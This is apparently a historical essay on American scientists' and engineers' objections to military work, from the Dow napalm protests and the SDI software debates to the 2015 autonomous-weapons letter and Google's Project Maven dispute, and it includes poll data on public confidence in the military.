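Students protested against the war and against Dow, which became notorious for making the incendiary napalm. The chemist Louis Fieser had developed napalm during the Second World War, when American forces used it against military and civilian targets, as Contakes and Jashinsky (2016) recount in *Ethical Responsibilities in Military-Related Work*. In 1965 the Air Force adopted a new formula that used polystyrene and asked Dow, a leading producer of the plastic, to bid for a contract. A small group of workers at a Dow plastics plant in Torrance, California, mixed the ingredients, according to The Pop History Dig. By 1967 Dow was the only producer.

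Protesters gathered at Dow Chemical's New York offices in May 1966. Students for a Democratic Society, the main organisation of the student left, rallied at Dow's headquarters that August, and in October students at Berkeley held the first campus demonstration. The movement's leaders wanted colleges to sell their Dow shares and bar the company's recruiters, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm*.

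Recruiters were easy to target because they came to campus. On 18 October 1967 hundreds of students at the University of Wisconsin blocked a building where Dow was interviewing. Police removed them by force and beat dozens bloody, and 19 officers needed hospital treatment, according to the Wisconsin Historical Society's *Dow riot (1967)*. At Harvard, 250 students barricaded a Dow laboratory director in a conference room for seven hours, as Time reported in *Students Ire Against Fire*. According to *Dow Chemical Recruiter Triggers U-M Teach-In* (1967), a local report preserved by the Ann Arbor District Library, a Dow representative who visited the University of Michigan that November could recall no comparable student protests during the Second World War or Korea, although American forces had used napalm in both.

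Dow's president, H. D. Doan, answered the protesters in a 1967 article in the company magazine, *Dow Will Direct Its Efforts Toward a Better Tomorrow*. He wrote that Dow made napalm because a company should supply what "our fighting men need" when it can. He thought this answer would have satisfied almost anyone 25 years earlier. Critics now compared Dow to the German industrialists who said at Nuremberg that they had only followed orders.

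Doan rejected the comparison because he thought the American government still represented its people. He saw its leaders as men "trying honestly and relentlessly" to solve complex problems, and said Dow would stop supporting them if they became despots. The board had reconsidered the contract when the protests began and decided to keep it. Doan accepted that history might judge the company for its choice.

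Doan trusted officials to be honest, and he was right that many students no longer did. But the students' case did not depend on cynicism about officials. By Doan's own account, some objected on principle that napalm was immoral in itself, while others said that American forces were using it indiscriminately against civilians. Doan answered the second charge by quoting a denial from the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, which could only persuade people who still trusted McNamara.

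The protests seem to have done Dow little harm in the short run. Doan could detect no effect on sales. Recruiting interviews were running ahead of the previous year's, and he saw no decline in the quality of the students. Doan had good reason to play down the damage, but Time also reported that Dow was signing up graduates at about the same pace as the year before. Some shareholders sold their stock in protest. Doan worried most about Dow's reputation, because a company that sold more than 800 products, including measles vaccine, was becoming known only for napalm. He admitted that Dow might already have lost outstanding future scientists and could suffer in many ways in the long run.

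Joyner and Bernius quote a much larger estimate of the damage, a New York Times reporter's judgement that the $5 million napalm contract "most likely cost Dow Chemical billions of dollars". They offer no calculation, and figures from the time make the estimate improbable. Doan put napalm sales at about $5 million in 1966, less than half of one per cent of Dow's total sales, which were therefore a little over $1 billion a year. To lose $2 billion, Dow would have had to lose a fifth of its sales every year for a decade.

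The claim of "billions" in losses is somewhat less absurd if the figure is in modern money. The Pop History Dig equates $5 million then with about $45 million in 2022, so $2 billion in 2022 money would be roughly $220 million in 1960s dollars. Losing 2% of sales for ten years would have been enough to reach that total. But nobody quoting the claim has produced evidence of even that loss, and comparing "billions" in modern money with a contract in 1960s dollars is misleading.

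Dow stopped making napalm in 1969, after losing the contract to another bidder. Student protesters had helped make the work unpleasant for Dow, but they had not stopped the supply of napalm.

Dow's shareholders showed little opposition to its napalm sales. The Medical Committee for Human Rights, which held Dow shares, wanted a vote on changing the company's charter to restrict those sales. Dow refused, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, did not oppose the refusal. A federal appeals court decided in *Medical Committee for Human Rights v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1970) that it could review the regulator's decision. Dow then held the vote. The proposal won less than 3%, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *SEC v. Medical Committee for Human Rights* (1972). Shareholders vote by the share, so the result is poor evidence of what ordinary people thought,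 and Dow had already stopped making napalm.

### Protests against military research

Michigan students also protested against the university's own classified research. Members of Students for a Democratic Society held a sit-in against it at the administration building a week before the teach-in about Dow. The sponsors of a petition at the teach-in were careful to say they had no connection with that group, according to the Ann Arbor District Library's report.

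Scientists began to organise on a larger scale in 1969. At MIT, graduate students and professors called on researchers to stop work on 4 March and spend the day discussing the misuse of science. About fifty professors signed a statement of aims and founded the Union of Concerned Scientists. They wanted to shift the emphasis of research from military technology to environmental and social problems. They also opposed particular projects, including a planned anti-ballistic missile system and chemical and biological weapons. They did not demand that scientists give up all military work, and the stoppage did not lead MIT to commit to giving it up.

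More radical students then protested against MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, which had designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and the Polaris nuclear missile. They wanted the university to keep the laboratory and convert it to civilian work. After large demonstrations in November 1969, MIT decided in 1970 to give up the laboratory. It became independent in 1973 as the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory and continued to design missile guidance systems. MIT kept its other big defence laboratory, Lincoln Laboratory.

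Events at Stanford took a similar course. In April 1969 students spent nine days occupying the Applied Electronics Laboratory, where researchers did classified work on electronic warfare. They demanded an end to classified research on campus. They also wanted the university to tighten its control of the Stanford Research Institute, a contract-research organisation it owned, and to stop the institute's work on chemical weapons and on counterinsurgency in South-East Asia. The faculty voted to restrict classified research, a real victory for the protesters. But the trustees chose to give up control of the institute, which separated from Stanford in 1970 and kept its military contracts. Protesters at both universities had hoped to redirect military research, but mostly they caused it to move to places where they had less influence.

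Science for the People grew out of a dispute among physicists. Charles Schwartz, a physicist at Berkeley, had proposed letting members of the American Physical Society vote on public issues such as the war. The members rejected the idea by a wide margin in 1968. Early the next year, Schwartz and several colleagues founded their own group, which soon added engineers to its name and later renamed itself after its magazine, *Science for the People*. Its members urged scientists to refuse weapons work and use their skills to help the poor, and they disrupted scientific meetings to press the point. They drew considerable attention but won no policy change comparable to Stanford's. They came closer to cynicism than the MIT professors, but many of them distrusted corporations and the scientific establishment as much as the Pentagon.

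Congress imposed the broadest limit on military research funding through the Mansfield Amendment, part of the military authorisation law for the 1970 financial year. It barred the Defense Department from paying for any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Mike Mansfield, the Senate's Democratic leader, wanted civilian agencies to support basic science so that universities would depend less on the military. Eisenhower had warned about that dependence in 1961. Congress loosened the wording a year later to require only a potential relationship in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense.

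The amendment did not give the protesters what they had asked for, because it threatened the military's most harmless grants, such as those for pure mathematics, and left weapons research alone. The Pentagon cancelled only a small part of its research, but managers became more cautious about work with no obvious military use. Their caution mattered to computer scientists because the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for much of the country's early work on computing and AI. Scientists who kept such grants after 1970 found it harder to argue that their work was not military.

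It is hard to know how many scientists and engineers disagreed with the protesters. The fifty signers at MIT were a small minority of its faculty. The physicists' vote of 1968 is the closest thing to a count, but a physicist who opposed the war could still have thought that a learned society should stay out of politics.

Dow's recruiting offers indirect evidence of younger engineers' views. The company planned more than 11,000 interviews at 330 colleges in the 1967–68 school year. Engineers were scarce, with fewer than 2,400 new chemical engineers available to employers in a then-recent year, according to Doan's article. A graduate who objected to napalm could therefore have easily found another job, yet Dow reported no shortage of applicants. This suggests that most young engineers did not object strongly enough to avoid Dow, but they may still have disapproved of napalm or the war.

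### The end of conscription

The draft gave young men a personal reason to care about the war. Until 1970 it also gave some young engineers a reason to do military work, because a job the authorities considered essential, including many at defence companies, could earn a deferment. President Nixon ended new deferments of this kind in April 1970. The government issued its last draft call in December 1972, and its power to conscript expired at the end of June 1973. The United States has had an all-volunteer force since then.

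Gradually, fewer civilians knew people in uniform. The forces had already shrunk as the war wound down, from about 3.5 million people on active duty in 1968 to 2.1 million in 1975. Volunteers also tended to stay longer than draftees, so fewer people passed through the ranks each year. But millions of veterans of the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam were still alive, and veterans made up about 18% of American adults in 1980. That share fell to about 6% by 2022, mostly because the older veterans died.

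In 1968, Americans who knew someone who had recently served in the military felt slightly warmer toward it than those who did not. They rated it 76 on the feeling thermometer, compared with 71 among those who did not, according to Margulies and Blankshain. Those who knew someone who had served in Vietnam rated it 77. Margulies and Blankshain find this notable because many of those connections came through an unpopular draft, which might have made people resentful.

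Even if contact caused all of that difference, losing contact would have cooled a person's feelings by only about five points. In the late 1990s some scholars expected trust to fall as fewer Americans had personal ties to the military, but by then confidence had recovered from its low after Vietnam. The volunteer force also had to compete for recruits, so it paid for market research and expensive advertising, and the advertising reached many civilians who no longer knew a soldier. An engineer who graduated after 1973 was therefore more likely to learn about the military from films, the news and its advertisements than from two years in the army.

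## Public confidence recovers while many computer scientists object, 1976 to 2016

The share of Americans who told Gallup they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military dropped from 58% in 1975, the year Saigon fell, to 50% in 1981. The GSS figure, which counts only those with "a great deal" of confidence in the people running the military, fell from 40% in 1976 to 28% in 1980. The war alone can't easily explain a decline that continued after the troops had come home. McKenney (2012), in *Public Confidence and the U.S. Military*, blames poor discipline, racial conflict, drug abuse and shortages of working equipment in the forces. Then, in April 1980, eight American servicemen died in a failed attempt to rescue hostages in Iran.

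### Two jumps in confidence

Confidence in the military later rose well above its 1975 level, while most other institutions declined. These are the shares with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence, from Gallup's *Confidence in Institutions*:

| Institution | 1975 | 1981 | Feb 1991 | 2001 | 2003 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The military | 58% | 50% | 85% | 66% | 82% | 73% |
| Organised religion | 68% | 64% | 59% | 60% | 50% | 41% |
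| Public schools | 62% | 42% | 44% | 38% | 40% | 30% |
| The Supreme Court | 49% | 46% | 48% | 50% | 47% | 36% |
| Congress | 40% | 29% | 30% | 26% | 29% | 9% |
| Big business | 34% | 20% | 26% | 28% | 22% | 18% |

Average confidence in the eight institutions other than the military that Gallup asked about in both 1981 and 2016 fell from 39% to 26%. In 1981 Americans had more confidence in organised religion than in the military. The military first overtook organised religion in 1986 and topped Gallup's list every year from 1998 to 2016.

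*Self-Interest Well Understood* (Hill, Wong and Gerras, 2013) correctly puts the rise in confidence in the military at 28 points between 1981 and 2011, but 1981 was the lowest point in the series. Between 1975 and 2001 the rise was only 8 points. Gallup found confidence at 85% as the Gulf War ended in 1991, but it fell to 69% by October, one point above the previous year's figure. Confidence rose again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to 79% in 2002, and this time it mostly stayed above 70%.

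Other polls show the same two jumps even more clearly. In the GSS, 33% had a great deal of confidence in the military in 1990 and 61% in 1991. The figure had fallen to 40% by 2000, the same as in 1976, then rose to 56% in 2002 and was still 55% in 2012. According to Allen and colleagues, about 20% of Americans had a "very favorable" view of the military in the late 1980s, 29% in July 2001 and 59% in May 2002. So most of the lasting recovery came after September 2001, more than 25 years after the Vietnam War.

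Only Harris's series of polls covers the years before confidence in the military fell. Hill and colleagues report that Harris found 61% of respondents had a great deal of confidence in the military in 1966, 28% in 1981, 44% in 2001 and 57% in 2011. Harris changed its wording during this period, so the similarity between the 1966 and 2011 figures may be partly coincidence. Still, the recovery is very hard to reconcile with the idea that the military permanently lost the public's confidence because of Vietnam. Margulies and Blankshain found that even baby boomers, who came of age during the war, had little trust in the military when young but consistently high trust as they aged. In 2016, 82% of Americans aged 50 to 64 told Gallup they were confident in the military, compared with 60% of those under 30.

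### Explanations for the recovery

Hill and colleagues, who worked at the US Army War College, give the armed forces much of the credit for the recovery in public confidence. In their account, the volunteer force became competent, punished its own wrongdoers and kept out of party politics. If confidence depends on competence, it should rise after victories and fall after defeats. The Gulf War and the failed rescue in Iran both fit this pattern. McKenney adds the invasions of Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989. Gallup's figure rose by 5 points around each, barely more than sampling error.

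Iraq and Afghanistan fit the theory much less well. The share of Americans who thought invading Iraq was the wrong decision rose from 22% in March 2003 to 54% in February 2007, and by the mid-2010s most considered both wars unsuccessful. Yet confidence in the military was 7 points higher in 2016 than before the wars began. Hill and colleagues reply that the public blames civilians for failed wars, because generals now advise in private and then carry out whatever the president decides. This is plausible, but it makes the theory almost impossible to refute, since the military gets credit for victories but no blame for defeats. Margulies and Blankshain point out that people may blame politicians because they already trust the military more. They also found that confidence changed in much the same way among people very interested in military affairs and people with no interest, although the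 first group should have known more about how the wars were going.

*Gaining Trust While Losing Wars* offers a narrower explanation that is easier to check. The forces suffered organisational and professional breakdowns after Vietnam but not after Iraq. This fits the low point in confidence in 1981 and the high level in 2016, but it doesn't explain the sudden jump in 2002.

Hill and colleagues also argue that Americans stopped fearing their own army because they seldom encounter it. The Pentagon closed 350 installations between 1989 and 2005. People on active duty fell from 1.5% of the population in 1970 to 0.48% in 2010, and in that period federal troops enforced order at home only once, during the Los Angeles riots of 1992. But Hill and colleagues offer no poll that measures fear of the army, and a gradual retreat from daily life can't account for a 13-point rise in one year. The fear also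 wasn't very common to begin with, since only 21% told Gallup of a similar fear in 1945.

After 2001, political party became the best predictor of a person's confidence in the military, ahead of sex, race and education. Burbach found that Republican confidence rose sharply after the September 11 attacks, while Democratic confidence settled only slightly above its earlier level. In 2016 Gallup found that 82% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats were confident. But the recovery was not limited to Republicans. Confidence had risen in every group Burbach examined, and 59% of liberals were confident in 2016.

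The evidence is less clear on Burbach's other finding, that people have more confidence in the military when their own party holds the White House. If that effect were large, Republican confidence should have dropped when Barack Obama took office in 2009. In the selected years compared by the blog Just the Social Facts (2024), Republican confidence stayed high throughout his presidency, and Democratic confidence barely changed apart from an unusually high figure in 2011. Burbach's analysis deserves more weight than the blog's averages because it used every GSS from 1973 to 2016 and adjusted for other differences between people. The two results are compatible if the president's party matters but other influences, such as the memory of 2001, often matter more.

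Social pressure may also inflate reported confidence in the military. *Thank You for Your Lip Service?* (Golby and Feaver, 2019) draws on NORC interviews with about 4,500 Americans in the summer of 2019. Telling some respondents that an overwhelming majority considered it a patriotic duty to support the troops raised the share with high confidence by about 10 points, while telling others that confidence was falling lowered it by about 4. When asked directly, 86% agreed that they had quite a lot of confidence in the military, compared with 72% when the survey used a method that concealed each person's answer.

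That 14-point gap is good evidence that some people exaggerate their confidence in the military. Exaggeration can explain the recovery only if social pressure grew over time, and nobody ran the same experiment in 1975 for comparison. As a rough upper limit, it could account for nearly all of the recovery, since subtracting 14 points from Gallup's 2016 figure leaves 59%, almost exactly the 1975 level. This assumes that nobody exaggerated in 1975 and that Gallup's question would produce the same gap. *Thanks for Your Service* (Feaver 2023) treats social pressure as one influence among several, alongside party and the public's belief in the military's competence and ethics.

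Guilt may be part of why people who will never serve praise the military. The sociologist Charles Moskos called this mixture of guilt and easy gratitude "patriotism-lite". But guilt is unlikely to be the main cause, because civilians with no connection to the forces, who should feel it most, are the least enthusiastic. Margulies and Blankshain found that between 2004 and 2012 people who had served rated the military about 5 points warmer on the 100-point thermometer than people who had not. The praise also has substance, since from 1973 to 2018 GSS respondents with a great deal of confidence in the military were the most likely to say that the country spent too little on defence.

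But distance from the military clearly did not stop people from thinking well of it. Americans who had never served still rated it about 80 out of 100. In 1968, people who knew no recent serviceman had rated it 71. Gallup observed in 2011 that confidence tends to be higher when American forces are in action. This pattern fits both jumps but not Vietnam, when Harris's figure halved during the war. The draft may account for some of the difference, since after 1973 Americans could support a war without risking being drafted to fight in it.

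Americans could be confident in the military and still doubt what it told them. In 2013, according to Defense One (2019), 26% of Americans thought the military was giving the public an accurate view of the war in Afghanistan, and 54% thought it was not. Gallup found 76% confident in the military that same year. If both polls were accurate, at least 30% of Americans were confident in the military but doubted its honesty about the war. That doubt is closer to cynicism than anything the confidence question measures, so the recovery in confidence refutes only part of the claim that Americans remained cynical after Vietnam.

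Confidence in the military varied somewhat with education. Over the four decades to 2012, according to Smith and Son, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the people running the military was 10 points lower among the college-educated than among those who had not finished high school. The college-educated share was 24 points higher for the scientific community and 9 points higher for major companies, so graduates were not generally cynical about institutions. An engineer with moderate views of the Pentagon may simply have been a typical graduate.

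### Strategic Computing and its critics

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum attacked his colleagues' lack of curiosity about the uses of their Pentagon-funded research. When he asked what a large speech-recognition project was for, he learned that the navy hoped to control its ships by voice. He thought researchers should ask such questions before accepting funding.

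In October 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, announced Strategic Computing, a plan to spend about $600 million over five years on AI and the fast computers it needed. DARPA promised each service a demonstration: a vehicle that drove itself across country for the army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots for the air force, and a system to help run a battle around an aircraft carrier for the navy. It also expected events in missile defence to move so fast that commanders would have to rely almost completely on automated systems.

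The plan alarmed Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). The group grew out of an electronic mailing list on which staff at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto began in 1981 to discuss the danger of nuclear war. The staff had recent reasons to worry about computers in particular. In November 1979 the American warning system had shown a training exercise as a Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip had caused more false alarms.

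In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman wrote CPSR's assessment of Strategic Computing. They argued that a computer system can behave badly in any situation its designers did not foresee, and that war produces many such situations. Expert systems, the fashionable AI programs of the time, had the same weakness because they applied rules collected from human specialists. DARPA had written as if AI could supply the judgement that ordinary software lacked, and CPSR thought this would give politicians and the public a false sense of security. CPSR also argued that automation would speed up fighting and leave people less time to decide, which would create demand for more automation. It concluded that nobody should use such systems for decisions that could have devastating consequences.

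This argument doesn't depend on a low opinion of officers. Ornstein had helped to build the ARPANET, the Pentagon's computer network and a forerunner of the internet. The argument also doesn't rule out all military AI. It leaves room for programs like DART, which the armed forces used during the Gulf War to plan the movement of troops and supplies, because mistakes in shipping schedules are seldom devastating.

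The critics were right about the technology of the 1980s. In a 1985 demonstration, the army's vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at roughly walking pace. DARPA had spent about a billion dollars on Strategic Computing by the time the programme ended in 1993, without producing the machine intelligence the agency had hoped for.

### Parnas and the missile defence software

President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1983, a shield meant to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Critics nicknamed it Star Wars. In 1985 the programme's office recruited David Parnas, a leading researcher on software design, to a panel on the computing the shield would need. Parnas recalled in *SDI* (1988) that the panel paid $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and sent the office eight short essays explaining why.

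Parnas was an unlikely critic, having worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years. He wrote in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) that his conclusions did not rest on "objections to weapons development in general". The New York Times (1985) reported that he remained a consultant to the navy after he resigned.

His argument starts from the difference between software and other engineering products. In a bridge or an amplifier, a small change in the load or signal causes a correspondingly small change in the result, so engineers can test a few cases and calculate what happens in between. They cannot do this with software, because a program can be in a vast number of states, and one wrong symbol can produce a wildly wrong result in a state nobody has tested. Computer hardware has many states too, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits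 that engineers can test exhaustively. Programmers cope by dividing a large program into small parts, but the parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee.

Programmers therefore make software reliable by using it, finding its faults and correcting them. Parnas mentioned programmers who flew to navy ships by helicopter to fix code, and trucks from Vietnam with debugging notes still on their walls. The shield's software could not go through this process, for several reasons:

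- Its designers would not know exactly what enemy warheads and decoys looked like, and the enemy could change them on the day of the attack.
- It would run on a network of sensors, weapons and computers, and the attack itself might destroy an unpredictable part of that network.
- Nobody could test it under realistic conditions without a nuclear war.
- The battle would be over too quickly for people to intervene, let alone correct the program.

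Parnas concluded that no one could have enough confidence in the system to rely on it. This is a stronger objection than saying that software has bugs. The shield might have worked, but the United States could not have known that it would, so it would still have had to keep its nuclear missiles. A realistic test would have removed this doubt, but better programming would not have.

Other experts disagreed with Parnas. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* reported that some members of his own panel thought he had acted too hastily, since the panel existed to find problems and try to solve them. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, wrote in his notes *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevented people from verifying even the most complex programs. In a letter that July, McCarthy (1985) accused the sceptics of "speaking beyond their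 competence" to help the campaign against SDI. The charge of a hidden political motive fits Parnas poorly, given his record. McCarthy's technical point is stronger, but verification can show only that a program matches its specification, not that the specification describes the enemy's decoys correctly.

The Eastport Study Group (1986), a panel from industry, government and universities, gave the official reply. It judged the computing feasible with technology the country could develop within several years. But it criticised the tightly centralised designs that contractors had proposed, and wanted a looser network whose parts could keep working independently in battle. That would have reduced the damage from any single fault, but it would not have made realistic testing easier. The United States never built the shield Reagan had described, so neither side's prediction was tested.

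Parnas later also argued that it was wrong for scientists to accept money for a task they knew to be impossible, even if the research might be useful for something else. He was dismayed that some colleagues did so, and his account attributes any self-serving motives to the scientists.

### The pledge to refuse missile defence money

While Parnas was on the panel, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois were drafting petitions against SDI, which they soon merged into one pledge. The signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". In the text preserved by the American Physical Society, they called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and of "dubious scientific validity". They also feared that the mere participation of prestigious universities would help it win money from Congress.

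Physics Today reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge by 13 May 1986, including majorities in 59 physics departments. At Princeton, the signers included 42 of 56 physics faculty and senior researchers and 25 of 42 mathematicians, according to *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*, a press report from October 1985. The organisers later counted nearly 60% of the combined faculties of 20 leading physics departments as signers. That figure is quoted alongside the UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985), a similar protest by computer scientists.

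These numbers are impressive for a profession that had depended on military money since the Second World War, but many signers gave up little. A particle physicist who had never wanted an SDI grant, for example, lost nothing by refusing one. When the programme's research office began recruiting academics in the spring of 1985, it received about 3,000 inquiries. Some may have come from people who were only curious, but plenty of scientists were clearly willing to consider the work.

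A ballot of the American Mathematical Society is more informative because it also counted members who disagreed. Shulman reports in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that about 7,000 members voted, nearly twice the usual number. A resolution against lending SDI "a spurious scientific legitimacy" won 57% of the vote. Members also voted against military funding of mathematics, so their objections went well beyond SDI. This did not necessarily reflect hostility to the armed forces, since scientists had long worried about sponsors' control of research.

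The pledge left its signers free to take other military money, and their stated reasons concerned only SDI. They doubted that it would work and expected it to provoke the Soviet Union into building more missiles. These were separate objections, because a reliable shield would have removed the first and perhaps made the second worse. Opponents of SDI also disagreed about how far to press their colleagues. At Cornell, some wanted to ban SDI research from the campus but then dropped the idea. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina expressed deep concern about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution about pressuring researchers who wanted to take part.

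### Refusing military money altogether

A few computer scientists went further than the pledge. Terry Winograd of Stanford had become famous around 1970 for SHRDLU, a program he wrote with Pentagon support that discussed a world of toy blocks in English. He later stopped taking military funding and became president of CPSR. His 1987 paper on Strategic Computing and the universities concentrated on how such funding influenced research. An engineer could admire the army and still accept his argument that a department relying on one rich sponsor would gradually come to study what the sponsor wanted, even without orders.

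Benjamin Kuipers objected more directly. He was a Quaker and had been a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War, though the Pentagon had paid for his graduate studies in AI. In the late 1970s he looked for money to continue his research on how people form mental maps, and found that the Pentagon was interested because the work might help cruise missiles find their targets. He turned to medical applications instead and built a long career without military grants. He objected on principle, and a more accurate missile would have troubled him at least as much as an unreliable one.

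The Vietnam War shaped Kuipers's career, so the argument that engineers' objections came from that war is true of some individuals. But he objected to killing, which is different from distrusting what generals say.

### The counterculture and Silicon Valley

Joyner and Bernius traced part of Silicon Valley's coolness towards the Pentagon to the counterculture. The fullest account of that influence is *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) by the Stanford media historian Fred Turner, but it supports their argument less than one might expect.

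In 1964, Turner writes, student protesters at Berkeley hung punched computer cards around their necks, because computers stood for the impersonal bureaucracies that ran the universities and the Cold War. By the 1990s many people saw computers as tools of personal freedom. To explain the change, Turner divides the young rebels of the 1960s into two groups. The New Left marched against the war and wanted political power. The people he calls New Communalists gave up on politics, moved to communes in large numbers and hoped to change society by changing their own minds, with the help of suitable tools.

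Stewart Brand, a former army officer, first published the *Whole Earth Catalog* for the communes in 1968. It reviewed books and equipment for people who wanted to live independently. Over the next decades, Brand and his circle brought together former communards, computer engineers and business people, first in print and later on an early online community called the WELL. When *Wired* magazine began in 1993, its writers described the internet in much the same language of self-reliance and small, equal communities.

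In Turner's account, the counterculture that reached Silicon Valley had borrowed many of these ideas from the military research it rebelled against. The New Communalists read Norbert Wiener, whose theory of control and communication grew partly out of his wartime research. Turner also argues that their informal, cooperative way of working resembled the culture of the military research laboratories, where engineers, scientists and officers worked across professional boundaries. The counterculture's distrust of hierarchy could make a programmer as impatient with IBM or the tax office as with the Pentagon.

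Turner studied a network of writers and entrepreneurs and did not measure what ordinary engineers thought. Thousands of engineers never shared Brand's ideals or easily combined them with defence work. Lockheed's plant in Sunnyvale, which developed missiles for the navy's submarines, was one of the valley's largest employers for much of the Cold War.

### The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons

By 2015 machine learning had improved so much that AI researchers worried that autonomous weapons would work. On 28 July the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The letter called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". More than a thousand people had already signed it, including Stuart Russell, an author of the leading AI textbook, and Demis Hassabis, head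 of the AI company DeepMind. Thousands more signed later.

The letter concerned fully autonomous weapons, such as a small armed drone that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria. It did not cover cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, for which people choose the targets. The signers thought fully autonomous weapons would be feasible within years rather than decades.

Parnas had argued that nobody could trust the software for a missile shield, and the signers of the 1985 pledge called SDI scientifically dubious. The signers of the 2015 letter feared instead that autonomous weapons would spread and be misused, dangers that better engineering would make worse. They argued that if one major power developed such weapons, others would follow, and that because the weapons would need no rare materials, they would become cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Terrorists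 could buy them on the black market, and dictators or warlords could use them to control their populations or kill members of an ethnic group.

James Franck and his colleagues had feared a similar arms race over the atomic bomb in 1945. Neither group's objections depended on a low opinion of the American armed forces. The 2015 signers worried mainly about what would happen once others had the weapons, and they accepted that AI could make battlefields safer, especially for civilians. They also feared that a public backlash against killer robots would harm the rest of their field.

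The letter did not represent all AI researchers, because it recorded only the views of those who agreed with it. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, had argued for years that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers, and he preferred a temporary halt to a permanent ban. He may be right about a robot that a careful army designs and supervises, but the signers' main worry would remain, because a warlord could copy the weapon without its restraints.

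## The Google protest against Project Maven, 2017 to 2019

AI researchers gave up little by signing the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, because few of them worked on weapons. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a contract their own company had already signed, and about a dozen resigned over it.

The contract was for Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in April 2017 because its drones were filming more than its analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, describes five people who stared at a screen of drone video all day and still missed a lot. Maven used computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images. Conger and Cameron reported in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that the first aim was to detect vehicles and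 other objects in up to 38 categories. The system could also help the military track people as they moved to and from different places.

The early software examined each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and analysts in Somalia soon stopped using it, as Manson recounts in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026).

Google joined Project Maven in September 2017. It told Conger and Cameron that it was supplying open-source tools from TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. Google said the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

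The Pentagon wanted much more than that. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran Maven day to day, told Manson that he had first hoped for DeepMind and then for Google Brain, the company's two leading AI laboratories, but secured neither. Google Cloud, which was looking for customers, took the work. Cukor wanted Google to produce the vision algorithms and a "Google Earth for war", a digital map on which an officer could click on a dot, take its coordinates and target it. In the scheme Jungherr and colleagues used for their survey, such a map would count as lethal decision support, even though a person would still choose the target. It is unclear how much of this plan Google's managers understood, but Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) mentions internal emails suggesting that the company's own plans were more ambitious than it had said.

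### The letter and the resignations

Many Google employees first heard of Maven in late February 2018, when information about it spread on an internal mailing list. Conger and Cameron published the story in March. Staff then wrote a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel Maven and to adopt, publish and enforce a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

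*Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reports that more than 3,100 people, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed the letter by 4 April. By the start of June, it had more than 4,000 signatures. Pulse's *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI* puts the workforce of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at 70,000, so just under 6% had signed.

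The demand reads like a principled objection, since the signers wanted no part in warfare technology even if it never made a mistake. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and the chairman of a Pentagon advisory board, had described a narrower concern the previous autumn, when he said that people in technology worried about the military-industrial complex "using their stuff to kill people incorrectly".

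The letter also expressed some distrust of an assurance to staff from Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers answered that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help with those tasks. They were right to doubt the official description. Manson found that Maven's staff were trying from the beginning to put AI on drones, and she calls the campaigners' worries "well-founded". Cynicism could explain the signers' doubt, but so could an engineer's knowledge of how easily people can reuse image-recognition software.

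About a dozen employees had decided to resign by mid-May. In Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018), some of them say that people, rather than algorithms, should do such potentially lethal work, or that Google should do no military work at all. But much of their disillusionment was with Google itself. They thought executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less interested in employees' objections. Some also disliked the company's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its handling of diversity.

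Academics supported the protest with an open letter organised by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. According to the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military*, they asked Google to end the contract, keep its users' personal data out of military operations and support a ban on autonomous weapons. Lucy Suchman, who co-wrote the letter, had helped write the 1984 critique of the Pentagon's Strategic Computing plan.

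### What Google conceded

On 1 June 2018 Greene told her staff that Google would let the contract lapse when its 18-month term ended in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google therefore refused the letter's first demand, to cancel it. In *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018), Greene wrote that the company "honors its contracts" and would finish the work it owed.

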